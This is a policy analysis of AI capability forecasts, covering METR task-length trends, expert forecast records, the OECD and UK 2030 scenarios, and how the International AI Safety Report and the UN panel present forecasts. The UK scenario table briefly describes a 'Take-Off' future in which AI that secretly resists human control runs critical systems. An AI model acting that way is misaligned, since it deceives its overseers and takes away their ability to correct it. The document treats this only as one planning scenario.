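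Results from 2026 fit the faster rate better. METR's 80% horizon reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Bengio and colleagues had projected tasks of "several hours" by 2027, so their forecast came true early. At a doubling time of seven months, the climb from 30 minutes should have taken about 18 months, but only about nine passed between the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and May 2026. Some of the jump may come from METR's new set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If the 30-minute starting point is raised by the same amount, the climb would take 14 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

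The 89-day rate is harder to trust. METR warned that the trend depends on the mix of tasks. For the period since 2023, the old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new set gave 131, though the models were mostly the same. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it moves a forecast date by only a month or two.

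Measurements also become unreliable when a system can do nearly everything in the test. METR warns against relying on horizons above 16 hours measured with the tasks it was using in May. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An 80% horizon of about three hours is safer to quote because it is well within the range of the tasks.

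Every projection in the table is well beyond the longest tasks measured, which take people about 30 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern. Horizons would rise sharply if tasks lasting between a week and a month were all about equally hard, and would stall if difficulty suddenly increased.

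METR has since added much longer tasks. On 20 November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. Anyone drafting an official text now should start from this update and quote the recent and long-run rates side by side.

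### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks have clear goals and checkable results because a program has to score the answers. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people and tasks, that its goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that AI systems will master messy tasks later, but that messiness doesn't slow their rate of improvement. But even the messiest tasks were marked automatically, so the test provides little evidence about work where people have to judge the result.

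Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The second objection matters less for a trend than for a single horizon. If the people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. The bias would distort the doubling time only if it differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because METR estimated the length of most of its longest tasks.

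Data from AI companies' own work pose a more serious challenge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI has released about its internal research. He finds that the 80% horizon on this work grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, would predict. The figures cover one company over a few months, so they cannot establish a new long-run rate. But they measure the kind of work governments want to know about, and extrapolations of METR's trend overestimated progress on it.

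METR found a similar gap when it tried AI on an open research problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and an older Anthropic model turned out to be noise. The task was hard because people had already refined the record many times, but most research starts from a similar position.

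According to Newsroom America, METR asked models in its November update to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Companies can train models intensively on problems with checkable answers, but it is harder to train them this way for work such as choosing a research direction. Progress on coding may therefore be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues included much of this in their report. They limited the projection to well-specified software tasks and noted that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses. The UN panel was less careful because it described the measured trend as applying to "certain software tasks" but did not repeat that limit in its projection.

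### Scoring the experts

Official reports have also quoted expert forecasts, and AI progress has already outpaced some of them. The experts who gave AI an even chance of reaching 55% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2027 also gave it an even chance of reaching 75% by 2030. The best score in the UN panel's report is 88%, up from 19% in January 2025.

However, the forecast and the score may not cover the same problems. Bengio and colleagues say the forecast was for "undergraduate-level" problems, but they describe the whole benchmark as about one quarter International Mathematical Olympiad level, half graduate level and one quarter research level, with no undergraduate part. The UN panel's 88% is for Tiers 1 to 3, which seem to be the same three groups.

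If the experts were forecasting the score on all three tiers, 88% exceeds both of their figures. If they were forecasting only the easiest quarter, an overall score of 88% could include a score as low as 52% on those problems, but only if AI had solved every research-level problem while failing almost half of the easy ones. That is very unlikely, so the experts' figures look too low either way. A secretariat should still check which problems the original question covered before telling ministers that the experts were wrong.

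Even with matching problems, one score above a median is weak evidence of bias, because half of all outcomes should be above the median if forecasters are well calibrated. If a reader thinks the experts are equally likely to be well calibrated or habitually too slow, and that 90% of outcomes would beat the medians of experts who are too slow, one outcome above the median raises the probability that they are too slow from 50% to 64%. The 2027 and 2030 forecasts do not count as two tests, since the same score beat both. The size of the gap is stronger evidence, because AI passed the experts' median for 2030 about four years early.

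The UN panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success in 2028, and experts expected it in 2030. METR's trend points to an earlier date. The horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At a doubling time of seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 14 months to delay that until the start of 2028, and to about 32 months to delay it until the start of 2030. Neither forecast has failed yet, but both imply a sharp slowdown.

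### Evidence of slower progress

Some forecasters have become less confident that AGI is close. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, compared with the 2031 date that Grace and colleagues reported for 2025. The two dates may come from differently worded questions, so the change could be smaller than it looks, but a year of rising benchmark scores did not necessarily bring AGI forecasts forward.

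The economic evidence is weak too. The UN panel cites Danish data showing almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The study predates the models of 2026, but it is still a reason to be cautious about relying on users' own impressions.

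Forecasts of AI capabilities can be right even when the economic effects are weak. The UN panel points out that firms have to reorganise their work and train staff before a new technology raises output, as they did with electricity and computers. Bengio and colleagues write that healthcare systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years before widespread use.

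Forecasts show that the date AI reaches a given capability is a poor guide to economic change. A labour ministry could correctly predict when AGI will arrive and still be badly wrong about jobs. The UN panel describes a large study in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters estimated AI's effect on US productivity. The economists' median estimate was that AI would contribute 1.2 percentage points a year by 2030, or about 2 points if it progressed rapidly. Most of the disagreement was about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, rather than which level would arrive.

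### What this means for AGI forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, so the experts' only track record is on shorter-term forecasts. If the same experts keep underestimating progress in mathematics and software, their AGI dates may also be too late, which is a good reason to pay more attention to the early end of their forecasts. A government that plans only for the LEAP experts' median of 2050 ignores the 25% chance they gave, on the same condition, to AGI arriving in 2039 or earlier.

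The record does not justify moving the median itself by a fixed number of years. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. FrontierMath and METR's original software tasks cover a small part of that work, the part where companies can most easily train their models. Scores there would rise quickly if AGI were close, but also if current training methods worked well only on problems with checkable answers, so more mathematics scores cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations.

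The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel for short-term forecasts about less well-defined work. For example, it could ask what share of AI-designed tests METR's staff will find useful by the end of 2027, or what length of internal research task OpenAI will report that its models can complete 80% of the time. Within about a year, officials would have a record of how accurate forecasts were on the kind of work that AGI forecasts are about.

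## Writing scenarios when experts disagree

Nobody yet has a record of accurate forecasts about the kind of work AGI would involve, so governments have to plan while experts disagree by decades about when AGI might arrive. Scenario writers describe several futures and ask how a policy would do in each. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In these scenarios, which also appear in the *International AI Safety Report*, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

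### How the OECD team worked

The team first reviewed trends, using evidence up to October 2025, to find where progress might speed up or fail. Much of the evidence was mixed. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and the team cites an estimate that this growth could continue until 2030. But a training run at that scale might need about 6 gigawatts of power, nearly a third of what all US data centres use. The team was also unsure how much AI will speed up its own development. In trials at three large companies, developers using coding assistants completed 26% more tasks, whereas the experienced programmers mentioned earlier slowed down.

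The team then interviewed nine experts, and the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the draft scenarios.

The team used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in beta, to describe the four futures in the same terms. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Level 5 is roughly human performance. The OECD put the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every ability.

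### Nine experts and no tally

Eight of the nine interviewees work at universities: Álvaro Soto in Chile, Fredrik Heintz in Sweden, Gopal Ramchurn and Nick Jennings in the UK, Hiroshi Ishiguro in Japan, Stuart Russell in the United States, Susan Leavy in Ireland and Yoshua Bengio in Canada. The ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK's AI Security Institute. None came from an AI company, China or Africa.

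Hobbs and colleagues asked each of nine experts when, if ever, AI with little human input would outperform people at most relevant capabilities. The answers varied widely. Some experts thought that AI could plausibly match or far exceed people by 2030, while others doubted that it would match them even over decades. A third group expected slow progress until 2030 but human-level systems in later decades. Hobbs and colleagues attribute these views only to "some" and "other" experts, so a reader cannot tell how many held each one. Listing the answers would have shown how the group divided, although nine answers would not represent the field.

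When the team asked what they expected in 2030, the experts agreed on performance in line with the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. This more useful result appears in a late chapter but not in the executive summary, which says only that the experts' views aligned with the finding that all four scenarios are plausible.

### What AI can do in each future

| Scenario | Abilities at level 4 or 5 in 2030 | Software tasks AI completes half the time | Historical parallel |
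|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 0 of 9 | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft speeds |
| Progress slows | 1 of 9 | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 6 of 9 | 24 days | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | 9 of 9 | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 but are easier to use. People still write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. This would happen only if bigger models and more training in reasoning stopped bringing gains, or investment collapsed, with no major invention to compensate. The team's own evidence counts against this, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

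If progress slows, AI handles computer tasks that take a person hours or days, but users have to define each task clearly and review important decisions. Systems struggle to learn new skills after release, and robots work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. Progress would probably slow because larger models brought smaller gains, which would discourage investors, or because energy and data ran short.

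In a scenario where progress continues, a person sets the goal and the limits, and AI carries out long projects within them. Frequent retraining and a very large working memory let it learn on the job to some extent. This would require computing power to keep growing on its current path and developers to overcome many of today's weaknesses in memory, planning and problem solving.

If progress accelerates, AI can do almost all professional work in digital environments, pursue broad goals and revise its plans when circumstances change. An employer could treat such a system as a remote worker. Robots would still largely lag behind people at physical jobs. Reaching this level would probably take further gains from scale, new breakthroughs and AI contributing more and more to its own development.

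The task lengths in the table are easy to misread because the team counted each day as 24 hours. It started from 137 minutes, the best result it recorded for software before its evidence cutoff in October 2025. Eight doublings bring that to about 585 hours, which is 24 days by the team's count but about three and a half months for a person working normal hours. The two days in the slower scenario are 48 hours, more than a normal working week.

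The date of the acceleration scenario depends on a guess. The team assumed that the length of task AI can do first doubles in seven months, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The series 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … sums to 70 months, so the task length would become infinite in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values change the date. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 if the doublings did not speed up.

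### The British scenarios

The OECD scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK policymakers, also varies who controls AI, how safe it is, how widely people use it, what happens to jobs and whether countries cooperate.

The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published it in April 2025. It began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important and hard to predict, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

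In June 2026 the office rewrote all five uncertainties. It also split AI use and job losses into separate uncertainties, making six in total, because firms can use AI heavily without cutting staff.

| 2026 scenario | AI's cognitive abilities in 2030 | What else happens | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of tasks | Limited use and few job losses | AI Disappoints |
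| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of tasks | Freely downloadable models spread, and attackers outpace defenders | AI Wild West |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most tasks | An economic boom with stable unemployment | None |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most tasks | Recession-level unemployment, while profits go abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
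| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all tasks | AI that secretly resists human control runs critical systems | AI on a Knife Edge |

The office retired "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. It lowered the capability score of Open Frontier from 3 to 1, so the new set includes a future where AI does serious damage without rapid progress. It also added Augmented Growth, which gives the benefits of AI more space, and made room for it by merging "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off. Take-Off's safety score was cut from 4 to 1.

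The British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but one brings a boom and the other mass unemployment. A labour ministry would learn more from comparing those two than from the OECD set. The British scenarios are also easier to use for testing British policy, because they leave out any action by the UK government. The OECD team lists policy among the possible causes of a stall or an acceleration, so a ministry using its scenarios has to check that the policy it is testing is not already built into them.

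The two sets are not independent. The Government Office for Science thanks outside experts for advice or review, including Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper. The AI Security Institute, where Sandbrink works, helped produce the British update.

### One policy in four futures

Suppose a finance ministry is considering a national institute to test advanced AI models. It could fund nothing, fund a core team that can expand later, or fund a full institute now. The invented figures below show the net benefit over five years, in millions, compared with funding nothing.

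| Option | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core team, expanded if needed | 5 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Full institute now | −60 | −20 | 70 | 250 |

If progress stalls, a core team can keep up with models that hardly change, while a full institute pays for staff it doesn't need. If progress accelerates, the core team has to recruit staff and build secure facilities after dangerous models have arrived, so it prevents less harm than a full institute would.

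The core team does better than no institute in all four futures. The ministry can therefore reject "no institute" without knowing how likely each future is, which is the main attraction of scenarios.

The scenarios cannot settle the choice between the core team and the full institute. A ministry that wants to avoid a loss in any future would choose the core team. One that fears missing a large benefit would choose the full institute, which falls short of the best option by at most 65 million, against 150 million for the core team.

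The core team also needs a trigger for expansion. The Government Office for Science advises planners to decide what to measure to tell which future is approaching. The ministry could agree in advance to expand the team once AI reliably completes week-long projects whose results people have to judge, and set aside the money now.

### The argument over probabilities

Neither set of scenarios has probabilities, so readers can choose the future that suits them. The UK Department of Health and Social Care came close to doing this when it adapted the British scenarios. It treated high AI capability as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that the question for the health system is how to deploy advanced AI rather than whether it will exist. Demanding scenarios are good for finding weak points in a plan, but a health service that invests for Take-Off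 could waste a lot of money if Slow Burn happens instead, and the exercise could not reveal that risk.

Without probabilities, the finance ministry also cannot weigh the costs of its two remaining options across the four scenarios, which the OECD offers as a baseline for analysing future developments. If the ministry gives a stall a 10% chance and splits the probability left after stall and acceleration equally between the two middle scenarios, the full institute is the better choice when the chance of acceleration is above 12%. The pilot study's figures for a sudden speed-up describe a different event, but if the ministry used them as stand-ins, it would fund the core team on the superforecasters' 8% and the full institute on the experts' 20%.

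Hobbs and colleagues reply that the uncertainty makes likelihoods hard to assign, and that the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science goes further, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Another worry is practical: officials would probably quote a number from an intergovernmental body without its caveats, as people already do with the dates from expert surveys.

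This is a good argument against giving a single precise figure, but a weak one against giving any figures. An expert with little confidence can give a wide range, such as 5% to 25%, which still rules some things out. Both teams also make rough judgements of probability in words. The OECD's experts expected the middle scenarios. The British office expects a few companies to keep control of the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies compete at that level, is one of its less likely futures. Even "plausible" is a claim about probability, which one reader may take to mean 2% and another 25%. Readers who treat the four OECD scenarios as equally likely would choose the full institute, although nobody has argued for those odds.

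Adding probabilities to the scenarios would take some redesign. The OECD scenarios do not cover every possibility, the British ones overlap, and each detail in a story makes the story less likely. It would be better for a panel to forecast how many of the nine abilities the OECD will rate at level 4 or above in 2030, using simple bands: none, one to three, four to seven, or eight to nine. Each of the four OECD scenarios falls into a different band. The OECD team also wrote eight variations, such as "Forgetful AI", in which memory lags behind other abilities, and each is in the same band as its main scenario.

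The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its LEAP panel about scenarios for 2030, and the confusion over its 23% figure shows that the wording needs care. The OECD would also have to keep its indicators stable until 2030, which would be difficult because they are still in beta. The answers could also be as inaccurate as the experts' forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics. Even so, publishing the ranges from experts and superforecasters separately would be better than publishing nothing. The finance ministry would learn that its decision depends on whether the probability of acceleration is above or below 12%, and that informed people disagree about which it is.

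### What 2026 has made less plausible

In software, AI has already passed the point where progress stalls in the OECD team's scenario. In that scenario, the length of task AI can complete doubles once from the team's starting figure and then stops growing at about four hours. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts this length at about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper.

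The 80% horizon is less noisy, so it is a more reliable check. The OECD team put GPT-5 at 26 minutes. Adding 55% to allow for METR's new tasks gives 40 minutes, and doubling that once gives 81. By May 2026, METR was reporting 186 minutes. Progress in mathematics did not stall either, since FrontierMath scores jumped.

Nine months after GPT-5, the other three scenarios barely differ. The team's rules would raise those 40 minutes to 94 minutes if progress slowed, 98 if it continued and 100 if it accelerated. The measured result is well above all three, but this does not make acceleration the most likely scenario, because it also requires human-level social skills, creativity and continual learning, which software tasks hardly test.

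The slower scenario's forecast for software now looks too low. Its figure for mid-2030 is two days, which is only two doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026. Recent doublings have each taken less than five months, but these two would take more than four years. The scenario's description of how people work with AI has held up better. In it, AI excels at structured reasoning but needs people to define tasks and review decisions, which fits METR's November finding that models are weaker at work requiring judgement. The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet distinguish this scenario from the one where progress continues.

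A plateau could still come later. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then stop. Anyone using their scenarios now should replace the stall at 2025 levels with a later one at a higher level. The British office has already taken a similar approach, since even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

If the finance ministry drops the original stall scenario and splits that scenario's 10% probability between the two middle scenarios, the full institute becomes the better choice once the chance of acceleration is above 9%, down from 12%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 8%, the core team would still be narrowly better.

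## Putting forecasts into an international scientific report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, a single summary for governments of the evidence on advanced AI, also includes the OECD scenarios. Few officials will read the studies behind such a summary. They will quote its wording, so it matters who chooses the forecasts, who can object to them and how the writers describe disagreement.

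### How a forecast gets into the report

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues chose to include the pilot study's estimates of the chance of a sudden acceleration, 20% from AI forecasting experts and 8% from superforecasters. The writers have different views of the future. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, studies how AI might speed up its own development, while Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University has argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

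Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the government nominees, as well as 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bengio, as Chair, is ultimately responsible for the report, but it carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. An official therefore cannot quote the 20% estimate as Bengio's own, or as the view of the countries that nominated advisers.

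A nominee who found the 20% alarming could point out that the study was only a pilot, ask how many people took part, or suggest printing the superforecasters' lower figure beside it. If the writers agreed, they would change the sentence. The nominee could not make them remove the figure just because it was awkward for a government, or add a date for AGI that they thought unsupported. Companies, too, can only argue for changes, though they know more than most reviewers about unreleased systems and have a commercial interest in how the report describes them.

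More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but some projections in its section on future capabilities seem inconsistent. A box at the start of the section gives 125-fold growth by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models, while the text below it projects growth of about 3,000-fold by the same year. At the report's estimate of recent growth, fivefold a year, the first figure represents three years of growth (5³ = 125) and the second about five (5⁵ = 3,125). The section also projects that if algorithms keep improving at the top of the estimated range, sixfold a year, models in 2030 could reach the same performance with 10 to 100 times less computing power. Four years at that rate would give a factor of about 1,300. The figures may have different starting points, but the section does not explain the differences. One person assigned to recalculate every projection might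 have been more useful here than wide review.

The report makes no policy recommendations, which is sensible for a document full of uncertain forecasts. Whether a 20% chance justifies an expensive safeguard depends partly on how much risk a country will accept, and scientists have no special authority over that. Leaving out recommendations also makes it easier for countries with very different AI laws to use the same evidence. Some passages still come close to recommending policy. The report calls for contingency planning and says that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid changes in the rate of progress.

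### From computing power to capabilities

The series has become more specific about the future with each edition.

| Edition | Range of futures | Main numerical projections |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | The largest models of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as those of 2023 |
| First full report, January 2025 | Slow to extremely rapid progress | About 100 times as much by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030 |
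| Second report, February 2026 | Four OECD scenarios for 2030 | Length of software tasks, scores in mathematics, and the chance of a sudden acceleration |

The first two editions mainly projected inputs such as computing power. A minister can do little with a projection that developers will use a hundred times as much computing power without knowing what the resulting systems will be able to do. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explains that the team turned to the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios and forecasts, so that policymakers could better understand the range of possible outcomes. The Institute's forecasts extend beyond mathematics. Its experts expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, in the median scenario, and the deployment of self-driving vehicles to remain limited. Anyone can check the electricity forecast against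 official statistics.

The 2026 edition also needed forecasts more than its predecessor did. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Researchers can study those harms in systems already in use, but many of the remaining risks depend on systems that developers have not yet built.

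None of the three editions organised its account of the future around a date for AGI. The January 2025 report was about existing "general-purpose AI" and treated AGI as something separate, a possible future system with no agreed definition. The 2026 section on capabilities by 2030 does not use the term, although AI in its fourth scenario would meet the usual definition. Leaving the term out avoids a dispute over what it means. But ministers will still hear AGI dates from companies and newspapers, and the section does not help them judge whether 2031 or 2050 is more credible.

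### "Experts disagree"

The phrase "experts disagree" appears seven times in the 2026 section, counting a heading. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree about whether inputs can keep growing exponentially, whether gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other work, how soon AI will advance in specialised fields, whether automated research will speed up progress, and how quickly organisations will adopt AI. The section gives numbers from both sides only for the disagreement about automated research. For the others, a reader cannot tell whether the field is evenly divided or a few people dissent from a large majority.

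The writers also report "little expert consensus" on which path AI is most likely to take. They don't mention that the nine experts interviewed for the OECD expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios.

According to the executive summary, governments started the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks. But the report does not assign likelihoods to its four scenarios, and its chapter on risks warns that a risk's inclusion does not mean it is likely. The report found that events since January 2025 had largely matched the rapid trajectories described in the previous edition. This is a reason to give a stall less weight than before, but the report does not weight it differently from the other scenarios.

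Their caution is understandable, but the pilot study shows that the team could report a disagreement in numbers without claiming to resolve it. The 20% and 8% figures appear side by side, each with the name of its group, so readers can decide whom to trust. Presenting disagreements this way would have improved most of the other six passages.

### Forty members and no dates

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had far less time. It wrote its preliminary report in three months, met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. Its members promise not to take instructions from any government. The report represents a broad consensus among them, and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral". "Unilateral" is presumably a mistake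 for "unanimous", which suggests that the panel was working in a hurry.

Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That caution is hard to see in the panel's list of possible futures. Its long-term entries, which have no dates or probabilities, include self-improving agents, an exponential acceleration of the technology, and AI "deeply embedded as an economic actor".

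Leaving out dates may have made agreement possible. Suppose one member expects self-improving agents within five years, another within 20 and a third within 60. All three can accept "long-term", but they would have to argue about "by 2035". The drafting process kept a dramatic prediction, although critics say that consensus drafting flattens extreme views, and left out the details that would have revealed the disagreement.

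The panel can argue that a statement acceptable to 40 scientists from 37 countries carries more weight with governments than a list of personal guesses. This is a good defence of its findings about existing systems, because members can examine the same evidence. It is a weaker defence of forecasts, because members may agree on a sentence while expecting quite different outcomes. The panel says its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, so it could poll its members anonymously and publish the range of their answers.

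The forecasts for nearer periods have problems too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the mainstream adoption of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, as a short-term development, but Bengio and colleagues had described these systems as mainstream five months earlier. The medium-term list includes mature tools for understanding how models work and established governance frameworks. Those are closer to hopes than forecasts, and a government that read them as predictions might conclude that the problem of governing AI would be solved without its involvement.

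In an endnote to the list, the panel cites a 2025 AI Alliance Network study of what AI will look like in ten years, which drew on more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. The citation may mean that all three periods fit within a decade, but the panel does not say so.

The forecast also loses qualifications as it is summarized and reported. The list is headed "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories". The summary at the start of the same chapter drops "possible" and describes the field as advancing towards agentic networks and, ultimately, self-improving systems. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI. It also reported that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months. The panel had attributed that rate to one study of the length of certain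 software tasks.

The full report gives no date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Outside the reference list, the terms each appear once, in the same sentence, as labels that people sometimes apply to AI. The panel does not define either term. Leaving out a contested date was probably wise for a first report.

### Numbers for the economy

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much more willing to print numbers in its section on the economy. The forecasts it cites run from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation, in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. As a reference point for this range, the panel gives the median forecast elicited from a named set of forecasters, which is 1.2% a year for the United States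 by 2030.

However, the panel describes the 1.2% in two ways. In the main text, it is AI's contribution to total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the footnote, it is the economists' median forecast for growth in total factor productivity as a whole. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI, then on the footnote's reading AI would add only 0.4 percentage points, a third of the figure in the main text.

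The footnote is more likely to be right. An AI contribution of 1.2% a year would add up to about 6% in five years, while the estimates the panel calls intermediate put the gain in economic output at 5% to 7% over ten years. The typical economist would then be about twice as optimistic as those estimates, which would make the figure an odd anchor for the range. A finance ministry should check the original study before using the number.

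Despite this slip, the economics section shows that a consensus body can publish elicited forecasts. The panel could have done the same for AI capabilities, since it repeatedly cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which contains the 20% and 8% estimates. Instead, it wrote that "some forecasters" expect AI's role in writing code to speed up progress.

### What the climate panel does differently

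The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, deals with vague language by defining its terms.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

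IPCC authors rate their confidence separately from probability, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This lets them distinguish a 50% probability based on good evidence from one given because nobody knows.

A common scale for probability words would help readers of AI reports. Bengio and colleagues write that energy bottlenecks will "likely not" stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade, but they give no probability. Fixed probability ranges for such phrases would also let people score the authors. If a report called 30 predictions "likely", about 20 or more of them should come true.

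The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios, because they depend largely on what people decide to do, but it estimates how much warming would follow in each. In its 2021 report, the intermediate scenario very likely leads to warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by the end of the century. The OECD scenarios combine uncertainty about people's choices, such as investment and regulation, with uncertainty about the technology, such as whether larger models will keep improving. An AI report could separate the two by estimating, for example, how likely AI is to manage month-long professional projects by 2030 if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

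There are serious arguments against copying the IPCC. Climate scientists have physical laws and long records of observation, while AI forecasters have a few years of trends and rely heavily on judgement. A precise range could make a guess look like a measurement. The separate confidence scale partly addresses this, since authors can attach "low confidence" to a number and explain why. IPCC authors also rely on judgement when they choose a term, so the two fields differ only in degree.

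The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading IPCC sentences understood terms such as "very likely" as less extreme than the IPCC intended, even when they had the official definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

The pilot study shows a bigger weakness in the IPCC scale, on which both 8% and 20% are "unlikely". The finance ministry deciding whether to build a full testing institute needed to know whether the chance of acceleration was above 12%, and it could not have learned that from the word "unlikely". The word might also have reassured officials too much, because a 20% chance of a major disruption is high enough to plan for. AI reports should therefore print the numbers and add a statement of confidence.

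Governments also approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but it takes time and lets every delegation dispute the wording. Delegations would probably not approve a forecast date for AGI. The IPCC's full assessments take more than five years, which would be too slow for AI. An AI body could use probability ranges without requiring line-by-line approval.

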